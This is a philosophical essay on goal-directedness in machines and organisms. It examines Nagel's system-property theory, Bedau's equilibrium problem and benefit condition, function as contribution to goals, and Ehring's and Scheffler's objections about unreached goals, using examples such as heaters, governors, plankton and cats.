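The example also shows how directive organisation comes in degrees. If *B* and *C* can each slow to as little as 1 litre a minute, they can compensate until *A* reaches 8. If *B* jams at 3 and only *C* can slow down, the limit for *A* is 6. The second system is still directively organised, but less so. Nagel allowed for changes outside the system in the same way, by adding a variable for the environment, such as rain falling into the tank.

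Nagel's definition doesn't specify why *B* and *C* slow down. The system might measure the total at the tank's inlet and correct it by feedback. Or it might have a meter only on pump *A*, with a linkage that slows the other two by the right amount before any error reaches the tank. Both systems are directively organised under the definition.

Without the requirement that *G* be distinctive, a system with one goal would have an unlimited number of them. A pump that maintains a flow of 10 litres a minute, for example, also maintains a flow of less than 20 and a flow that isn't exactly 7. But it isn't obvious how to say in purely causal terms which states are distinctive, and defining the distinctive state as "the one the system is directed at" would be circular.

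Nagel's *G* also need not be a system's set point. Someone applying the analysis to temperature records of the room with the feedback heater would probably pick the 17 or 18 degrees at which the room settles, not the 20 on the dial. The room has stopped warming by then, so it is hard to say that it is "tending towards" 20.

Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, suggests that Nagel was thinking mainly of furnaces and less of homing torpedoes. A torpedo doesn't maintain a hit, so to apply the analysis to a torpedo or a falcon, we have to rely on the clause about tending towards *G* or treat being on course as the state the system maintains.

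### What orthogonality adds

Now suppose that a single pump supplies a steady 10 litres a minute through a pipe that forks into three branches. If somebody widens branch *A* so that it carries 5, the other two will carry 5 between them. The flows before and after could be the same as for the three pumps, but here no branch has compensated for a change in another. What goes into the pipe has to come out, so the three flows always add up to 10, and the middle row of the table, with 5, 3 and 4, is impossible.

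Nagel's condition of orthogonality distinguishes these cases. It requires the variables that govern a system to be independent, so that, within certain limits, any value of one is compatible with any simultaneous values of the others. The three pumps meet this condition because each could run at any speed whatever the others were doing, but the branches of the pipe do not meet it. Nagel took the idea from Sommerhoff and wanted it to exclude pendulums and marbles in bowls, but Bedau argues that it fails to exclude them.

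The parts of a working regulator aren't independent, which appears to be a problem for the theory. In a steam engine with a Watt governor, for example, the spread of the governor's arms depends on the speed of the engine. Nagel's answer was to consider the governor when it is "not hitched up to the engine". Any engine speed is then compatible with any spread of the arms, he said, and no known law of nature connects the two. The refined theory requires the variables to be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau traces this refinement to a criticism by the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. It means that a goal-directed system keeps its balance because of how it is put together, and that the laws of nature alone wouldn't guarantee this balance.

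This makes the theory depend on a distinction between laws of nature and facts about a particular structure. Nagel accepted that if the relation between governor and engine were a law of nature, the engine would no longer count as goal-directed. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, adds that the independence is relative to the laws we know, which Nagel regarded as an honest admission about the state of science. But it's odd if the steam engine's goal depends on what physicists have discovered. It would be more natural to say that whether the engine has a goal depends on the actual laws, and that our knowledge affects only whether we are entitled to say it has one.

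Nagel had raised a related doubt in 1961, in a passage that Suppes quotes at length. Before Newton, people thought that falling bodies and rising smoke were seeking their natural places, a view they gave up as physics improved. Nagel called it "at least an open question" whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an identifiable objective basis. Okasha reads both Nagel and his opponent, the biologist Ernst Mayr, as assuming that goal-directedness is an objective property. That fairly describes how Nagel argued in 1977, when he tested definitions against examples whose classification he took to be clear, but the 1961 passage is more cautious.

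### Water in the blood

Nagel's main biological example is the water content of the blood, which in mammals stays at about 90%. As Bedau describes it, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. Here *G* is a water content close to 90%. The relevant variables are the rates of these two processes and the rate at which water enters from the gut.

We can illustrate the analysis with made-up units, leaving out sweat at first. The gut supplies 3 units of water an hour to the blood, the muscles release 1 and the kidneys remove 4, so the amount in the blood is steady. When the animal drinks, the gut begins to supply 5. This is a primary variation, because if the muscles and kidneys carried on as before, the blood would gain 2 units an hour and soon be too dilute. Instead, the muscles stop releasing water, and the kidneys remove more than 5 units an hour until they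 have cleared the surplus that built up before they responded, then settle at 5. If the animal sweats heavily, the muscles release more water and the kidneys remove less.

The system is plastic because it returns to 90% from above or below, and through different combinations of kidney and muscle activity. It is persistent because the changes are in the right direction and roughly the right size to offset drinking or sweating. This holds only within limits, since an animal that goes without water for long enough will dry out whatever its kidneys do.

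The variables are also orthogonal in the relevant sense, because no law of nature prevents muscles from releasing water quickly while kidneys remove it slowly. That combination would make the blood too dilute, but the organisation of a healthy animal's body prevents it. Nagel was concerned with working bodies in *The Structure of Science* and the lectures, and Suppes (1980), in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, says the required independence holds for the normal range of the variables.

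A physiologist could establish all of this by measuring flows of water, without asking what kidneys are for or what the animal wants. If the theory is right, these facts are what it is for the system to have the goal of keeping the blood at 90%, and not just good reasons for saying that it has that goal.

### Why not an intention or a programme?

In the lectures of 1977, Nagel compared the system-property view with two alternatives.

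The first view models all goals on conscious human pursuit, where an agent has a mental representation of what she wants and acts because of it. This avoids backward causation, since the desire comes before the action. But Nagel thought it could not make sense of the goals of organisms without beliefs, of subsystems such as the kidneys and muscles, or of inanimate machines. Woodfield answered that our core concept of a goal involves wanting, and that we extend it to processes that come from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel replied with the development of a tadpole into a frog, which he regarded as a clear case of a goal-directed process. The inner state that guides it is perhaps some complex of genetic material, which does not resemble a desire in any useful sense.

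Okasha thinks that Nagel has a strong case about tadpoles, but that Woodfield may still be right in his wider suggestion that talk of goals in biology involves some anthropomorphism. One could accept that nothing in the tadpole is like a desire and conclude that its development doesn't literally have a goal. Nagel's objection works only against someone who agrees with him that it has one.

Mayr proposed the second alternative. He held that a goal-directed process, which he called "teleonomic", has an endpoint and follows an evolved programme, a set of instructions that exists before the process begins. The cell division that produces sperm and eggs has such an endpoint, as does a salmon's journey to the stream where it hatched. The programme may be closed, with its instructions fixed in the genes, or open, so that the animal can modify it by learning. Mayr granted that negative feedback often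 helps a process reach its endpoint, but thought feedback only improves the precision of a process the programme has already started.

Nagel had several objections. One was that a programme isn't sufficient for a goal. When a doctor taps a patient below the kneecap, the leg kicks, and the nervous system controls the kick as reliably as any programme could. But the knee-jerk reflex has no persistence. If someone holds the leg down, the patient's body doesn't look for another way to kick. Nagel also found the idea of an open programme obscure and hard to apply. And he argued that Mayr could not consistently exclude "teleomatic" processes, which reach their end automatically, without also excluding the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to keep. (Rosenblueth and colleagues would have been happy to lose the clock.)

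According to Okasha, Nagel's main objection was that we can reliably judge whether an organism's behaviour has a goal without observing the programme that controls it. Our judgement must therefore have some other basis. Okasha replies that this confuses how we tell that something has a property with what the property is. I think this reply is correct. People recognised gold by its colour and weight long before anybody knew about atomic numbers, but it doesn't follow that being gold consists in being yellow and heavy.

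The better reason to prefer Nagel's view is that it covers more cases. A Watt governor consists of metal balls, a shaft and a valve, and it contains no instructions unless "programme" means any arrangement of parts that brings about a result. If the word does mean that, the two views are hardly rivals. Suppes similarly says that they are consistent. An organism's genes might well make it plastic and persistent, and Nagel could accept that while denying that having a goal means having genes.

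### Goals without a history

On the system-property theory, a goal is what Tugby calls a "here-and-now" property. Natural selection explains why mammals have organs that regulate water, and engineers' plans explain why missiles have sensors, but neither is part of what it is for a system to have a goal. If two systems have the same organisation and would behave in the same ways, they have the same goals, even if one evolved and engineers built the other.

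An example from the philosopher Larry Wright, discussed by Okasha, shows the difference this makes. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright said the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them constant, which experiments with artificial lamps can show. He thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha corrects the biology, since the advantage is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but Wright's distinction holds up. Experiments with lamps can show what the plankton's movements respond to and compensate for now, but we need evolutionary history to explain why plankton move like this at all. If an experimenter's lamp led the plankton into a shoal of fish, they would still be achieving their goal of constant light, even though the behaviour would get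 them killed.

Someone who believes that evolution determines goals would say instead that the plankton's goal was to avoid predators, and that light was only a cue. The system-property theorist can answer that plankton don't adjust when light no longer indicates safety. This is an advantage of the theory, because it bases the goal on something we can test. But the theory may sometimes assign a goal that looks like a mere means.

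Even if goals are ordinary causal facts, biologists may still have a reason to use the language of ends. According to Tugby, Nagel thought the choice between explaining a process by its goal and explaining it mechanistically was a matter of emphasis. Explaining the kidneys' activity by its goal draws attention to where the process leads, while explaining the same process mechanistically draws attention to the conditions that produce it. Nagel concluded in 1961 that biology's use of teleological explanations gives it no special logic.

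### Functions as contributions to goals

Nagel and the philosopher Christopher Boorse used goals to explain functions. As Tugby states the definition, an item *X* performs the function *Y* for a system *S* at a time *t* if and only if *X*'s doing *Y* at *t* causally contributes to a goal of *S*. Shivering, for example, has the function of producing heat, because the heat contributes to the goal of keeping the body at 37°C.

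The goal-contribution account uses goals to distinguish a thing's functions from its other effects. Pumping blood is a function of the heart and making a thumping noise isn't, because only pumping helps the body reach any of its goals. Salmon reports that the philosopher Carl Hempel used heart sounds to show that functions can't simply be effects. Under a formula of Nagel's that Suppes quotes, the function of an item, during some period and in some environment, is to enable the system to do something, as chlorophyll enables green plants to perform photosynthesis. Because this formula doesn't mention a goal, it would also make thumping a function of the heart, since the heart enables the body to make that noise.

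Goals and functions then form a hierarchy, in which cells contribute to the goals of organs and organs to the goals of the whole animal. Tugby, citing Boorse, puts survival and perhaps reproduction at the top. The hierarchy helps with Wright's plankton example. Keeping the light constant is the goal of the plankton's daily movement, but it also has a function, because in normal water it contributes to their survival.

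The theory has to explain functions in terms of goals. If we could identify a system's goal only by first learning what its parts are for, the definition would be circular. Plasticity and persistence prevent this because we can test for them from the outside, without knowing the function of any part.

However, a definition tied to one moment has awkward results. Tugby requires a theory of functions to distinguish normal functions from accidental ones, and malfunction from having no function. Suppose a splinter of metal lodges in a wounded artery and accidentally stops the bleeding. The splinter contributes to survival, so by this definition it performs a function. A heart that has just stopped contributes nothing, so it performs none, although it surely has a function that it is failing to perform. Someone who holds this theory could say that an item has a function if things of its kind typically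 contribute to the goals of such systems. That seems right for hearts and splinters, but it no longer defines an item's function by what that particular item is doing at the time.

Philosophers also dispute what functions explain. Hempel observed that we can't deduce that an animal has a certain organ from the fact that the organ's job gets done, because something else might be doing it. Salmon's example is the jackrabbit, which loses heat through its large ears, while dogs pant and people sweat. Nagel replied that in a specific enough kind of organism, only one thing can do the job. A green plant can perform photosynthesis only with chlorophyll, so if it photosynthesizes, we can infer that it has chlorophyll. Salmon doubts that this works in general, and says that Nagel had doubts about extending it to human societies, where a different ceremony might have held the group together equally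 well.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, noticed that nearly everyone since Hempel and Nagel had assumed both that the point of ascribing a function to an item is to explain why the item is there, and that an item's function consists in its effects on a system that contains it. The definition of functions as contributions to goals needs only the second assumption. One can say that the jackrabbit's ears have the function of cooling it without claiming that this explains why it has ears and doesn't sweat.

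The definition needs a correct account of goals, because any mistake about goals carries over to functions. If a marble in a bowl had the goal of resting at the bottom, the sloping sides of the bowl would have the function of getting it there.

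## Does a marble settling in a bowl have a goal?

A marble settling in a bowl has a goal if plasticity and persistence are all that goal-directedness requires. Nagel conceded that the two properties belong to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". He thought that if all these processes had goals, calling a process goal-directed would no longer distinguish it from anything else.

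Bedau's "equilibrium problem" is to find a condition that excludes such systems. In his description, deflecting forces push a system away from some state and restoring forces bring it back. A gust of wind deflects a pendulum, for example, and gravity restores it. The state may be rest or a regular motion, such as the endless swing of a frictionless pendulum. We can't solve the problem by excluding everything that returns to an equilibrium, because the water content of a mammal's blood also does this, and Nagel regarded it as a clear case of goal-directedness.

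Some philosophers accept that simple physical systems have goals to a low degree. Bedau objects that there are far too many such systems, and that a malfunctioning system would be directed at the wrong goal. A faulty thermostat that held a room at 35 degrees, for example, would have the goal of keeping it at 35. He also rejects the view that an equilibrium becomes a goal when people take an interest in it, because there would then have been no goals before there were people, and organisms that nobody ever discovers would have none. Also, caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

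### A heated room and a warming bottle

When it is 0 degrees outside, the temperature of the room with the feedback heater obeys d*T*/d*t* = 18 − *T*. Now suppose somebody leaves a bottle of cold water outside on an 18-degree day. Heat flows into the bottle in proportion to the difference between its temperature and the air's. If the bottle is the right size and material, the water warms according to the same equation.

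If the room and the bottle both start at 10 degrees, they will both be at 15.1 degrees after an hour, 16.9 after two and 17.6 after three. If somebody later cools them both to 14, by opening the windows and dipping the bottle in a stream, they will both be back at 16.5 an hour after that. They are equally plastic and equally persistent with respect to being at 18 degrees, and nobody could tell from the two temperature records which came from the room with the heater. A theory based only on the path of *T* must therefore ascribe a goal to both or to neither.

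The experiments that tell the heater from the leaking wall, together with cutting off the fuel, also tell the room from the bottle:

- **Disabling the sensor.** Suppose that the heater carries on at its last output, 1.8 degrees an hour, after someone cuts the wire from the sensor. The room stays at 18 as long as nothing else changes. But if someone cools it to 14, it will have recovered only to 14.4 an hour later, and if the temperature outside drops to −10, it will cool towards 8 degrees instead of 17.
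- **Moving the set point.** When someone turns the dial from 20 to 22, the room warms to 19.8 degrees, although the weather and the walls are the same as before.
- **Cutting the energy supply.** Without fuel, the room cools towards 0.

The bottle of water has no sensor, dial or fuel supply to interfere with. But its resting temperature can change, since the water would warm to 19.8 degrees if the air did. A marble's resting place also moves when someone tilts the bowl. So a movable resting point is not enough to show that a system has a goal.

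A system's set point can also be unclear. The heater's output, 0.9(20 − *T*), equals 0.9(18 − *T*) + 1.8, so we could equally well describe it as having a set point of 18 and a constant extra output of 1.8. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that nothing inside a Watt governor corresponds to a "desired" speed. The governor is a proportional controller like the heater, and the engine settles at a slightly different speed for each workload.

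An integral controller, such as a car's cruise control, also responds to the accumulated error. A heater of this kind would keep raising its output while the room was below 20 degrees and keep lowering it while the room was above 20, so its output could stop changing only at 20, whatever the weather. Weinberger concludes that integral controllers must somehow keep track of their set point internally, whereas proportional ones need not. If having a goal required an internal set point, cruise control would have a goal and the Watt governor, one of Nagel's main examples, would not.

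Defining a goal by its dependence on energy fits more of the standard examples. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor". An attractor is a state that a system tends to return to after a disturbance, and it is far from equilibrium if the system needs a continuing flow of energy or material to stay there. The room's 18 degrees on a freezing day would meet this description, but the bottle's 18 degrees on a mild day would not.

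### Bedau's six conditions

Nagel hoped to solve the equilibrium problem with orthogonality, the independence of the variables that govern a system. But he didn't make clear which variables must be independent. Bedau considers the possible readings, along with some additions, and rejects six conditions.

Bedau begins with the requirement that at least two independent variables govern the system. This excludes an ideal pendulum and a marble in a bowl, but not a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band. The band's length changes with air temperature, which doesn't depend on gravity, so two independent variables affect the swing. He also imagines a pendulum hanging from a balloon. The balloon rises or sinks as atmospheric pressure changes, which slightly alters the pull of gravity on the bob. Neither pendulum seems to have a goal. These cases aren't especially far-fetched, since air resistance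 and wear affect almost any real pendulum. A marble in a bowl that floats on a choppy pond also meets the requirement.

Perhaps the temperature of the rubber band is irrelevant because it doesn't help bring the bob back. A mammal's kidneys and muscles both help restore the water content of its blood, so Bedau next considers requiring at least two independent *restoring* forces. His counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath it. Gravity and magnetism are independent, and both pull the bob towards its lowest point, but adding a magnet to a pendulum surely doesn't give it a goal.

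One might reply that the restoring forces must be coordinated as well as independent, and that gravity and the magnet don't work together. Bedau says that some complex equilibrium systems would still meet this requirement, but leaves the examples to another paper, *Naturalism and Teleology*. He also objects, in more detail, that the requirement excludes too much. The kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the concentration of water in the blood, so they are no more coordinated with each other than gravity is with the magnet. This objection depends on how much the kidneys and muscles of real mammals influence each other, and Bedau notes that his physiology simplifies Nagel's, which already simplified Cannon's.

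Another approach requires the deflecting forces to be independent of the restoring forces. This excludes all pendulums, but it also excludes most systems that have goals. A persistent system's restoring forces match whatever deflects it, as a heater's output matches the heat that the walls lose.

Nagel's repair was to ignore any balance that results from how a system is put together rather than from the laws of nature alone, as in a steam engine with a Watt governor. Bedau replies that if the bowl is shattered, a marble on the flat heap of fragments doesn't roll back when pushed, so the laws of nature alone don't guarantee a restoring force here either. Tugby writes that the ball in a bowl appears to fail Nagel's condition because the laws of motion fix both the displacing and the restoring forces. But those laws fix the restoring force only for a bowl of a given shape, just as they fix the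 flow of steam only for an engine with its governor attached, so Nagel's repair doesn't distinguish the two systems.

The last condition, which Bedau finds in the work of the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between the deflecting and restoring forces must not be simple and direct. Missiles and woodpeckers seem to meet this condition, but so can a pendulum that doesn't seem to have a goal. Bedau imagines one with the most indirect connections he can think of. He hangs it from a balloon by a rubber band, over an electromagnet, and attaches the whole thing to the bob of a second pendulum. He puts all of this in a gravity-free chamber, powers the magnet with a generator at a distant waterfall, and makes the chamber's temperature depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

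### Does every structural condition fail?

Bedau concludes that a system's causal dynamics don't determine whether it has a goal. His examples count against most of the six conditions, but even the failure of all six wouldn't show that every possible condition fails. He refers readers to *Naturalism and Teleology* for a general argument. He concentrates on theories that define goals by behaviour, and says only in a note that similar conclusions apply to theories about internal structure, such as negative feedback. The heated room is a reason to doubt this, because the room's internal structure distinguished it from the bottle.

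Negative feedback alone won't solve the equilibrium problem if the term is used broadly. Tugby says that pendulums and balls in bowls are clearly not negative feedback mechanisms. But Weinberger uses "feedback" for any causal loop by which a variable stabilises itself, and so finds negative feedback in a simple pendulum and in a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open.

Suppose 10 litres of water a minute flow into a bath, and the drain lets out half a litre a minute for every centimetre of depth. The water settles at 20 cm. If someone scoops out a bucketful, the water drains more slowly until the bath has filled up again. If someone widens the drain so that it lets out twice as much at any given depth, the water drops to 10 cm and the outflow returns to 10 litres a minute. If someone turns off the tap, the bath empties. The bath resists disturbances and depends on a flow from outside,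 but few people would say that it has a goal.

We could not distinguish the bath from a steam engine by holding fixed the quantity that each one stabilises, because this would break a stabilising loop in both systems. Weinberger points out that if we held the water at a fixed depth by some independent means, the outflow would no longer match the flow from the tap. Similarly, if we held the engine's speed fixed, the governor would no longer match the supply of steam to the workload.

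Disconnecting the governor from the steam valve and leaving everything else in place is more revealing. Steam still flows, the engine still runs, and the governor's arms still spread as the engine speeds up, but the flow of steam no longer depends on the speed. Cutting the sensor's wire does the same to the heater. We can't disconnect the bath's depth from its outflow in this way, because the water's weight pushes it through the drain. To stop the outflow from responding to the depth, we would have to replace the drain with something else, such as a constant-rate pump. Likewise, shattering the bowl stops the marble from coming back, but only by removing the surface that pushed it back.

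This suggests a seventh condition, a control link. Some part of the system must respond to the deviation, or to whatever is about to cause one, and must regulate a separate supply of energy or material that prevents or corrects it. It must also be possible to break the connection between that part and the supply without removing either. The condition covers a heater with only an outdoor thermometer as well as one with feedback, and it covers a Watt governor because it doesn't require an internal set point.

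Bedau's pendulums don't meet this condition. The rubber band and the balloon change how the bob swings, but they don't respond to its distance from its lowest point. The magnet's pull does depend on where the bob is, but that dependence can't be disconnected from the magnet. The elaborate pendulum needs a power supply and would lose its resting place if someone cut the cable from the waterfall, but nothing in Bedau's description makes the current depend on the bob's position. None of the many causal connections he adds does what the wire from the sensor does for the heater.

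We could add such a connection by having a light sensor measure how far the bob has swung and a circuit strengthen the current in the electromagnet as the distance grows. The pendulum would then meet the condition, and someone who accepts that a thermostat has a goal would have little reason to deny that this pendulum has one. Bedau might deny it because nobody benefits from where the bob comes to rest, but he would then be relying on his own theory and not on a case whose classification is obvious. Okasha observes that Nagel and Mayr tested their analyses against cases they thought they could already classify. That method can rule out a theory that ascribes a goal to the marble, but it probably can't settle whether a pendulum with a sensor has one.

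Bedau's counterexamples therefore don't defeat every structural condition. But the control-link condition has its own problems. It is vague about what counts as a separate supply or as leaving a part in place, and in living tissue it may be hard to break one connection without damaging the parts it joins. It also doesn't determine which outcome is the goal, so the heater's goal might be 18 degrees, 20 degrees or anything below 25.

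### Is benefit the missing ingredient?

Bedau argues that the marble and the pendulum lack a goal because their return to equilibrium is of no value to anything. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, a mammal from a steady temperature, and the owners of a steam engine from a steady speed, but water flowing downhill doesn't have to benefit anyone. Bedau proposes that benefit, or something close to it, is necessary for a goal, but does not claim that it is sufficient.

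Bedau tests this by giving the marble in a bowl a beneficiary, without changing how the marble rolls. In one example, the marble and bowl are an organ in an animal's body, and the animal keeps its balance as long as it keeps the marble at the bottom. In the other, they are an instrument that people place on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. Bedau says the marble and bowl now have a function and are at least parts of goal-directed systems.

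One objection is that Bedau has added an animal or a person along with the benefit, so the marble is now part of a larger system with a complex organisation. Bedau replies that being part of a complex system is not enough. A solar system with many planets, moons and comets could contain a simple equilibrium system, yet neither system would have a goal.

The reply shows only that not every kind of complexity is enough. An animal with a marble-and-bowl organ is organised in a particular way. The marble is part of a sensor, and its position helps to control the muscles that keep the animal upright. The examples therefore change both the marble's causal role and its usefulness, so they can't show which change matters. They also fit Nagel's theory quite well. Bedau says that the marble's behaviour has a goal-directed quality because it contributes to the goals of a larger system. On Nagel's view,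 that contribution gives the marble a function, as a coat peg has, but not a goal of its own.

To separate benefit from organisation, we need a case in which only one changes. For example, a floating log in a mountain pond might jam by chance against a loose slab in the stream that feeds the pond, so that the log and slab regulate the water level like the float valve in Ktesibios's clock. Nobody made this valve, and it benefits nobody. On a structural theory, the pond already has the goal of keeping its water level steady, or something close to a goal, but on Bedau's theory it has none.

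Suppose that some trout arrive that can live only at that depth. The pond's regulation now benefits them, though the log, the slab and the water behave exactly as before. On Bedau's view, the trout's arrival means the pond meets a necessary condition for having a goal, which it would no longer meet if they died out. He doesn't have to say that the pond now has a goal, because he doesn't claim that benefit is sufficient. But it seems more natural to say that the pond suits the trout.

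The pattern Bedau noticed also has a simpler explanation. Regulators take time and energy to build and run. Engineers rarely make one that nobody wants, and natural selection tends to remove organs that use a lot of resources without helping the animal. So we should expect most systems with goals to benefit something, even if benefit is not part of what it is to have a goal.

Natural selection might be what distinguishes goal-directed systems from marbles and pendulums, which did not evolve by it. Nguyen's *A Functional Naturalism* describes an earlier counterexample from Bedau, in which crystals undergo natural selection in a lifeless world where nothing has a function. Nguyen also argues that selection isn't necessary for a function. When biologists first assemble a living cell from non-living molecules, one part of it will take in resources for growth and repair, and the cell would die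 without that part. Taking in resources seems to be the part's function, although the cell has no ancestors.

To rule out the possibility that the function comes from the intentions of the cell's makers, Nguyen imagines a biologist who suffers a blow to the head, confuses that part with the one that stores information, and then builds an exact duplicate of the cell. The part still has the function of supporting growth and repair, even though its maker intended it to do something else. Nguyen uses the example to defend the view that functions in biology are inherently evaluative. But the example gives no reason to explain functions by benefit rather than by organisation, because a cell that feeds and repairs itself also has the kind of organisation that Nagel described.

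### Harmful and useless goals

An animal's goal can be bad for it. Plankton whose goal was constant light followed an experimenter's lamp into a shoal of fish. Bedau could reply that the behaviour usually benefits plankton, but suppose fish learned to wait wherever the light was right, so that the behaviour harmed every plankton in the lake. The plankton would still adjust their depth whenever the light changed. If Bedau said they had lost their goal, he would have to explain what they were now doing. If he said they kept it because the behaviour had benefited their ancestors, the goal would depend on history rather than present benefit.

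Bedau allows in a note that a goal-directed system need not actually be of value, as long as an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be. This qualification covers many useless machines. A thermostat in an abandoned house can have the goal of keeping the rooms warm, because its manufacturer expected it to be useful. But the qualification relies on somebody's beliefs or intentions, so accepting it means giving up the attempt to explain goals without them. It also doesn't help with the plankton, whose movements nobody planned.

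The note also makes the requirement less unified. For a plant or a kidney, value means a real benefit to an organism, but for an abandoned thermostat it may mean only that somebody once expected a benefit. Beliefs about value also don't cover every human goal. A gambler driving to a casino has the goal of getting there, even if she knows that gambling is ruining her and believes that nothing good will come of the trip. If wanting to go were enough to give the trip value for her, "value" would mean little more than being wanted.

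The weapon that Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined, which hunts down innocent people contrary to its designer's intentions, is a harder case. Killing them benefits nobody, and nobody intended or expected it to, so on Bedau's account it is not the weapon's goal, however persistently the weapon chases them. This conclusion will appeal to those who think the weapon is malfunctioning, and it avoids Bedau's complaint that defective systems would be directed at the wrong goal. But the people running away need to predict where the weapon will turn next, and knowing whether the killing benefits anyone won't help them do that.

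### Can benefit be defined without goals?

According to Bedau, to say that *X* is good for *Y* is roughly to say three things:

1. *Y* is the kind of thing that has interests of its own.
2. What is good for *Y* doesn't depend on the value that anybody else places on *Y*.
3. *X* promotes those interests or is part of them.

Water is good for a plant in this sense, although a plant presumably has no desires. Bedau contrasts the plant with the vortex that forms when a bath drains, which also needs a continual supply of water to keep going. The water isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests. So being good for something must involve more than helping it to continue.

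One might object that this account puts values into nature, while science deals only in facts. Bedau answers that the relevant values aren't moral ones. Water is good for a plant in the sense that it makes the plant healthier, and we can discover this by studying plants. He adds that his theory only links goals to values, so someone who thinks that people project values onto the world could say the same about goals. This defence is reasonable, but its second part won't satisfy anyone who hoped that plants would have goals even if there were no people.

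Bedau has a harder time explaining the difference between the plant and the vortex. He says that explaining it would require a theory of value, and he relies on the widely shared belief that plants have interests while sticks and solar systems don't. If we say that a plant has interests because, unlike a vortex, it grows, repairs itself and turns to the light in order to stay alive, we are explaining its interests by its goals. The explanation becomes circular if we then explain its goals by what is in its interests.

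Bedau has three replies to the charge of circularity. First, the circle appears only if we define a thing's good by its natural function or end, and there are other theories of value. Second, even if we do define it that way, whether there is a circle depends on the details of the theory. Third, he argues that a circle might not be a flaw, since goals and values could form a family of ideas that we have to understand together. We can grasp what a goal is without noticing that it involves value, so learning that it does would still be informative.

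The last reply is a fair defence of Bedau, who grants that his suggestion might mean abandoning a purely descriptive account of goals. It would not satisfy someone who wants to explain goals without presupposing them. That person needs one of the other theories of value, and the familiar ones work best for creatures with minds. Warmth might be good for a woodpecker because it feels pleasant, or food because the woodpecker wants to eat, but neither explanation applies to a plant or a bacterium. A theory that based all interests on feelings and desires could avoid the circle, but organisms without minds would then have no interests. By Bedau's condition, they could have goals only if some person valued what they did.

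## How can a system have a goal it never reaches?

Some systems clearly have goals that they never reach. A missile may chase a decoy until its fuel runs out, and a cat may wait all night outside a hole with no mouse in it. Most people would say that a marble has no goal, even though it repeatedly returns to the bottom of its bowl. Barandiaran and Rama argue in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* that anyone who explains behaviour by its goals has to allow for error, because the explanation presupposes that the system could fail.

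The definition of plasticity makes it hard to explain how the cat can have a goal it never reaches, because a system is plastic only with respect to an outcome it achieves.

### Ehring's objections to Nagel

Ehring criticised Nagel's version of the theory in *The System-Property Theory of Goal-Directed Processes* (1984). Tugby reports two of the article's counterexamples.

The first case is Ehring's bird of prey, which tries to kill its victims but keeps wounding them instead. Suppose it dives from various heights, follows every turn its victim makes, and ends up wounding it. This behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to wounding, so Nagel's analysis implies that the bird's goal is to wound rather than to kill.

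The second is a man called Smith, who apparently has the goal of accelerating a spaceship beyond the speed of light. No spaceship could reach that state, so Nagel's analysis implies that Smith doesn't have the goal.

If the examples work, the bird shows that plasticity and persistence with respect to an outcome are not enough to make it a system's goal, and Smith shows that neither is necessary. Tugby also mentions a lottery example, from Ehring's *Negative Feedback and Goals* (1984), that raises doubt about whether goals require plasticity and persistence. A lottery might raise this doubt because someone who buys a ticket has the goal of winning but can do nothing to make up for an unlucky draw.

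The example of the bird is less decisive than it looks, because a defender of Nagel could ask how we know that the bird is trying to kill. Suppose that, over a whole day, it attacks again whenever its victim is still moving and stops when the victim dies. These corrections would point to killing as its goal. If it instead flies off after every wound and ignores any victim that happens to die, we could hardly say that it was trying to kill, unless we meant that its ancestors killed or that it wants to. On the system-property theory, neither is part of having a goal, so an example that relied on them would assume that the theory is wrong.

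The hardest case for Nagel is a bird whose victims always escape, wounded, before it can attack again. The bird's actual behaviour fits both goals equally well, so a defender of Nagel has to say what the bird would have done if a victim had stayed where it was.

### No success, or too many goals?

The philosopher Lowell Nissen complained that accounts like Braithwaite's are theories of "trial and success". They cover systems that have reached their goals in a range of conditions, but leave out behaviour that never reaches its goal. Scheffler had made a similar point in 1963, arguing that Braithwaite's account lets us ascribe a goal to a system only if we have seen similar behaviour succeed in the past.

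This might be enough for the cat, since other cats have caught mice by crouching outside holes. It isn't enough for a new type of missile that flies once, develops a fault and crashes. Even for the cat, past successes seem to be the wrong kind of fact, because on the system-property theory a system's goal depends on how it is organised now. Other cats' successes may be evidence of this cat's goal, but they can't give it that goal.

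Requiring negative feedback makes the problem worse. If feedback consists of signals from the target, as in the 1943 paper, then a cat at an empty hole receives none. Tugby attributes this objection to Nissen and to the philosopher Justin Garson.

Scheffler noted that Braithwaite could begin to deal with failure by no longer requiring the chain of causes to reach the goal. But this leads to another problem, which Scheffler called the "difficulty of multiple goals". A cat crouching by a mousehole could be after a mouse or a bird. If nothing comes out of the hole and no bird lands nearby, it is unclear what makes the mouse the goal rather than the bird.

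Tugby stresses that the problem goes beyond evidence. If a cat's goal were a fact about its brain, an observer who couldn't tell which goal it had would be ignorant of that fact. But if having a goal consists in behaving in a certain way, and the cat's behaviour fits several goals equally well, there is no further fact about which of them it has.

Success doesn't solve the second problem either. A cat that catches a mouse also gets some exercise, frightens the other mice and pleases the homeowner.

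### If a mouse had come out

Woodfield pointed out in 1976 that the obvious remedy was to define goals by what a system would do as well as what it does. Some versions of the theory already did this. Tugby notes that Sommerhoff used counterfactuals to define directive correlation, and Nagel said the kidneys and muscles would have responded differently if more or less water had entered the blood.

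Applied to the cat, the simplest version says:

The cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would have caught a mouse by persistent means had one come out of the hole.

"By persistent means" requires the cat to compensate for the mouse's attempts to escape, so a mouse running into its mouth would not be enough. The definition doesn't contain the words "goal", "want" or "intend", and it can be true of a cat that never sees a mouse. It also seems to explain why the cat's goal is a mouse.

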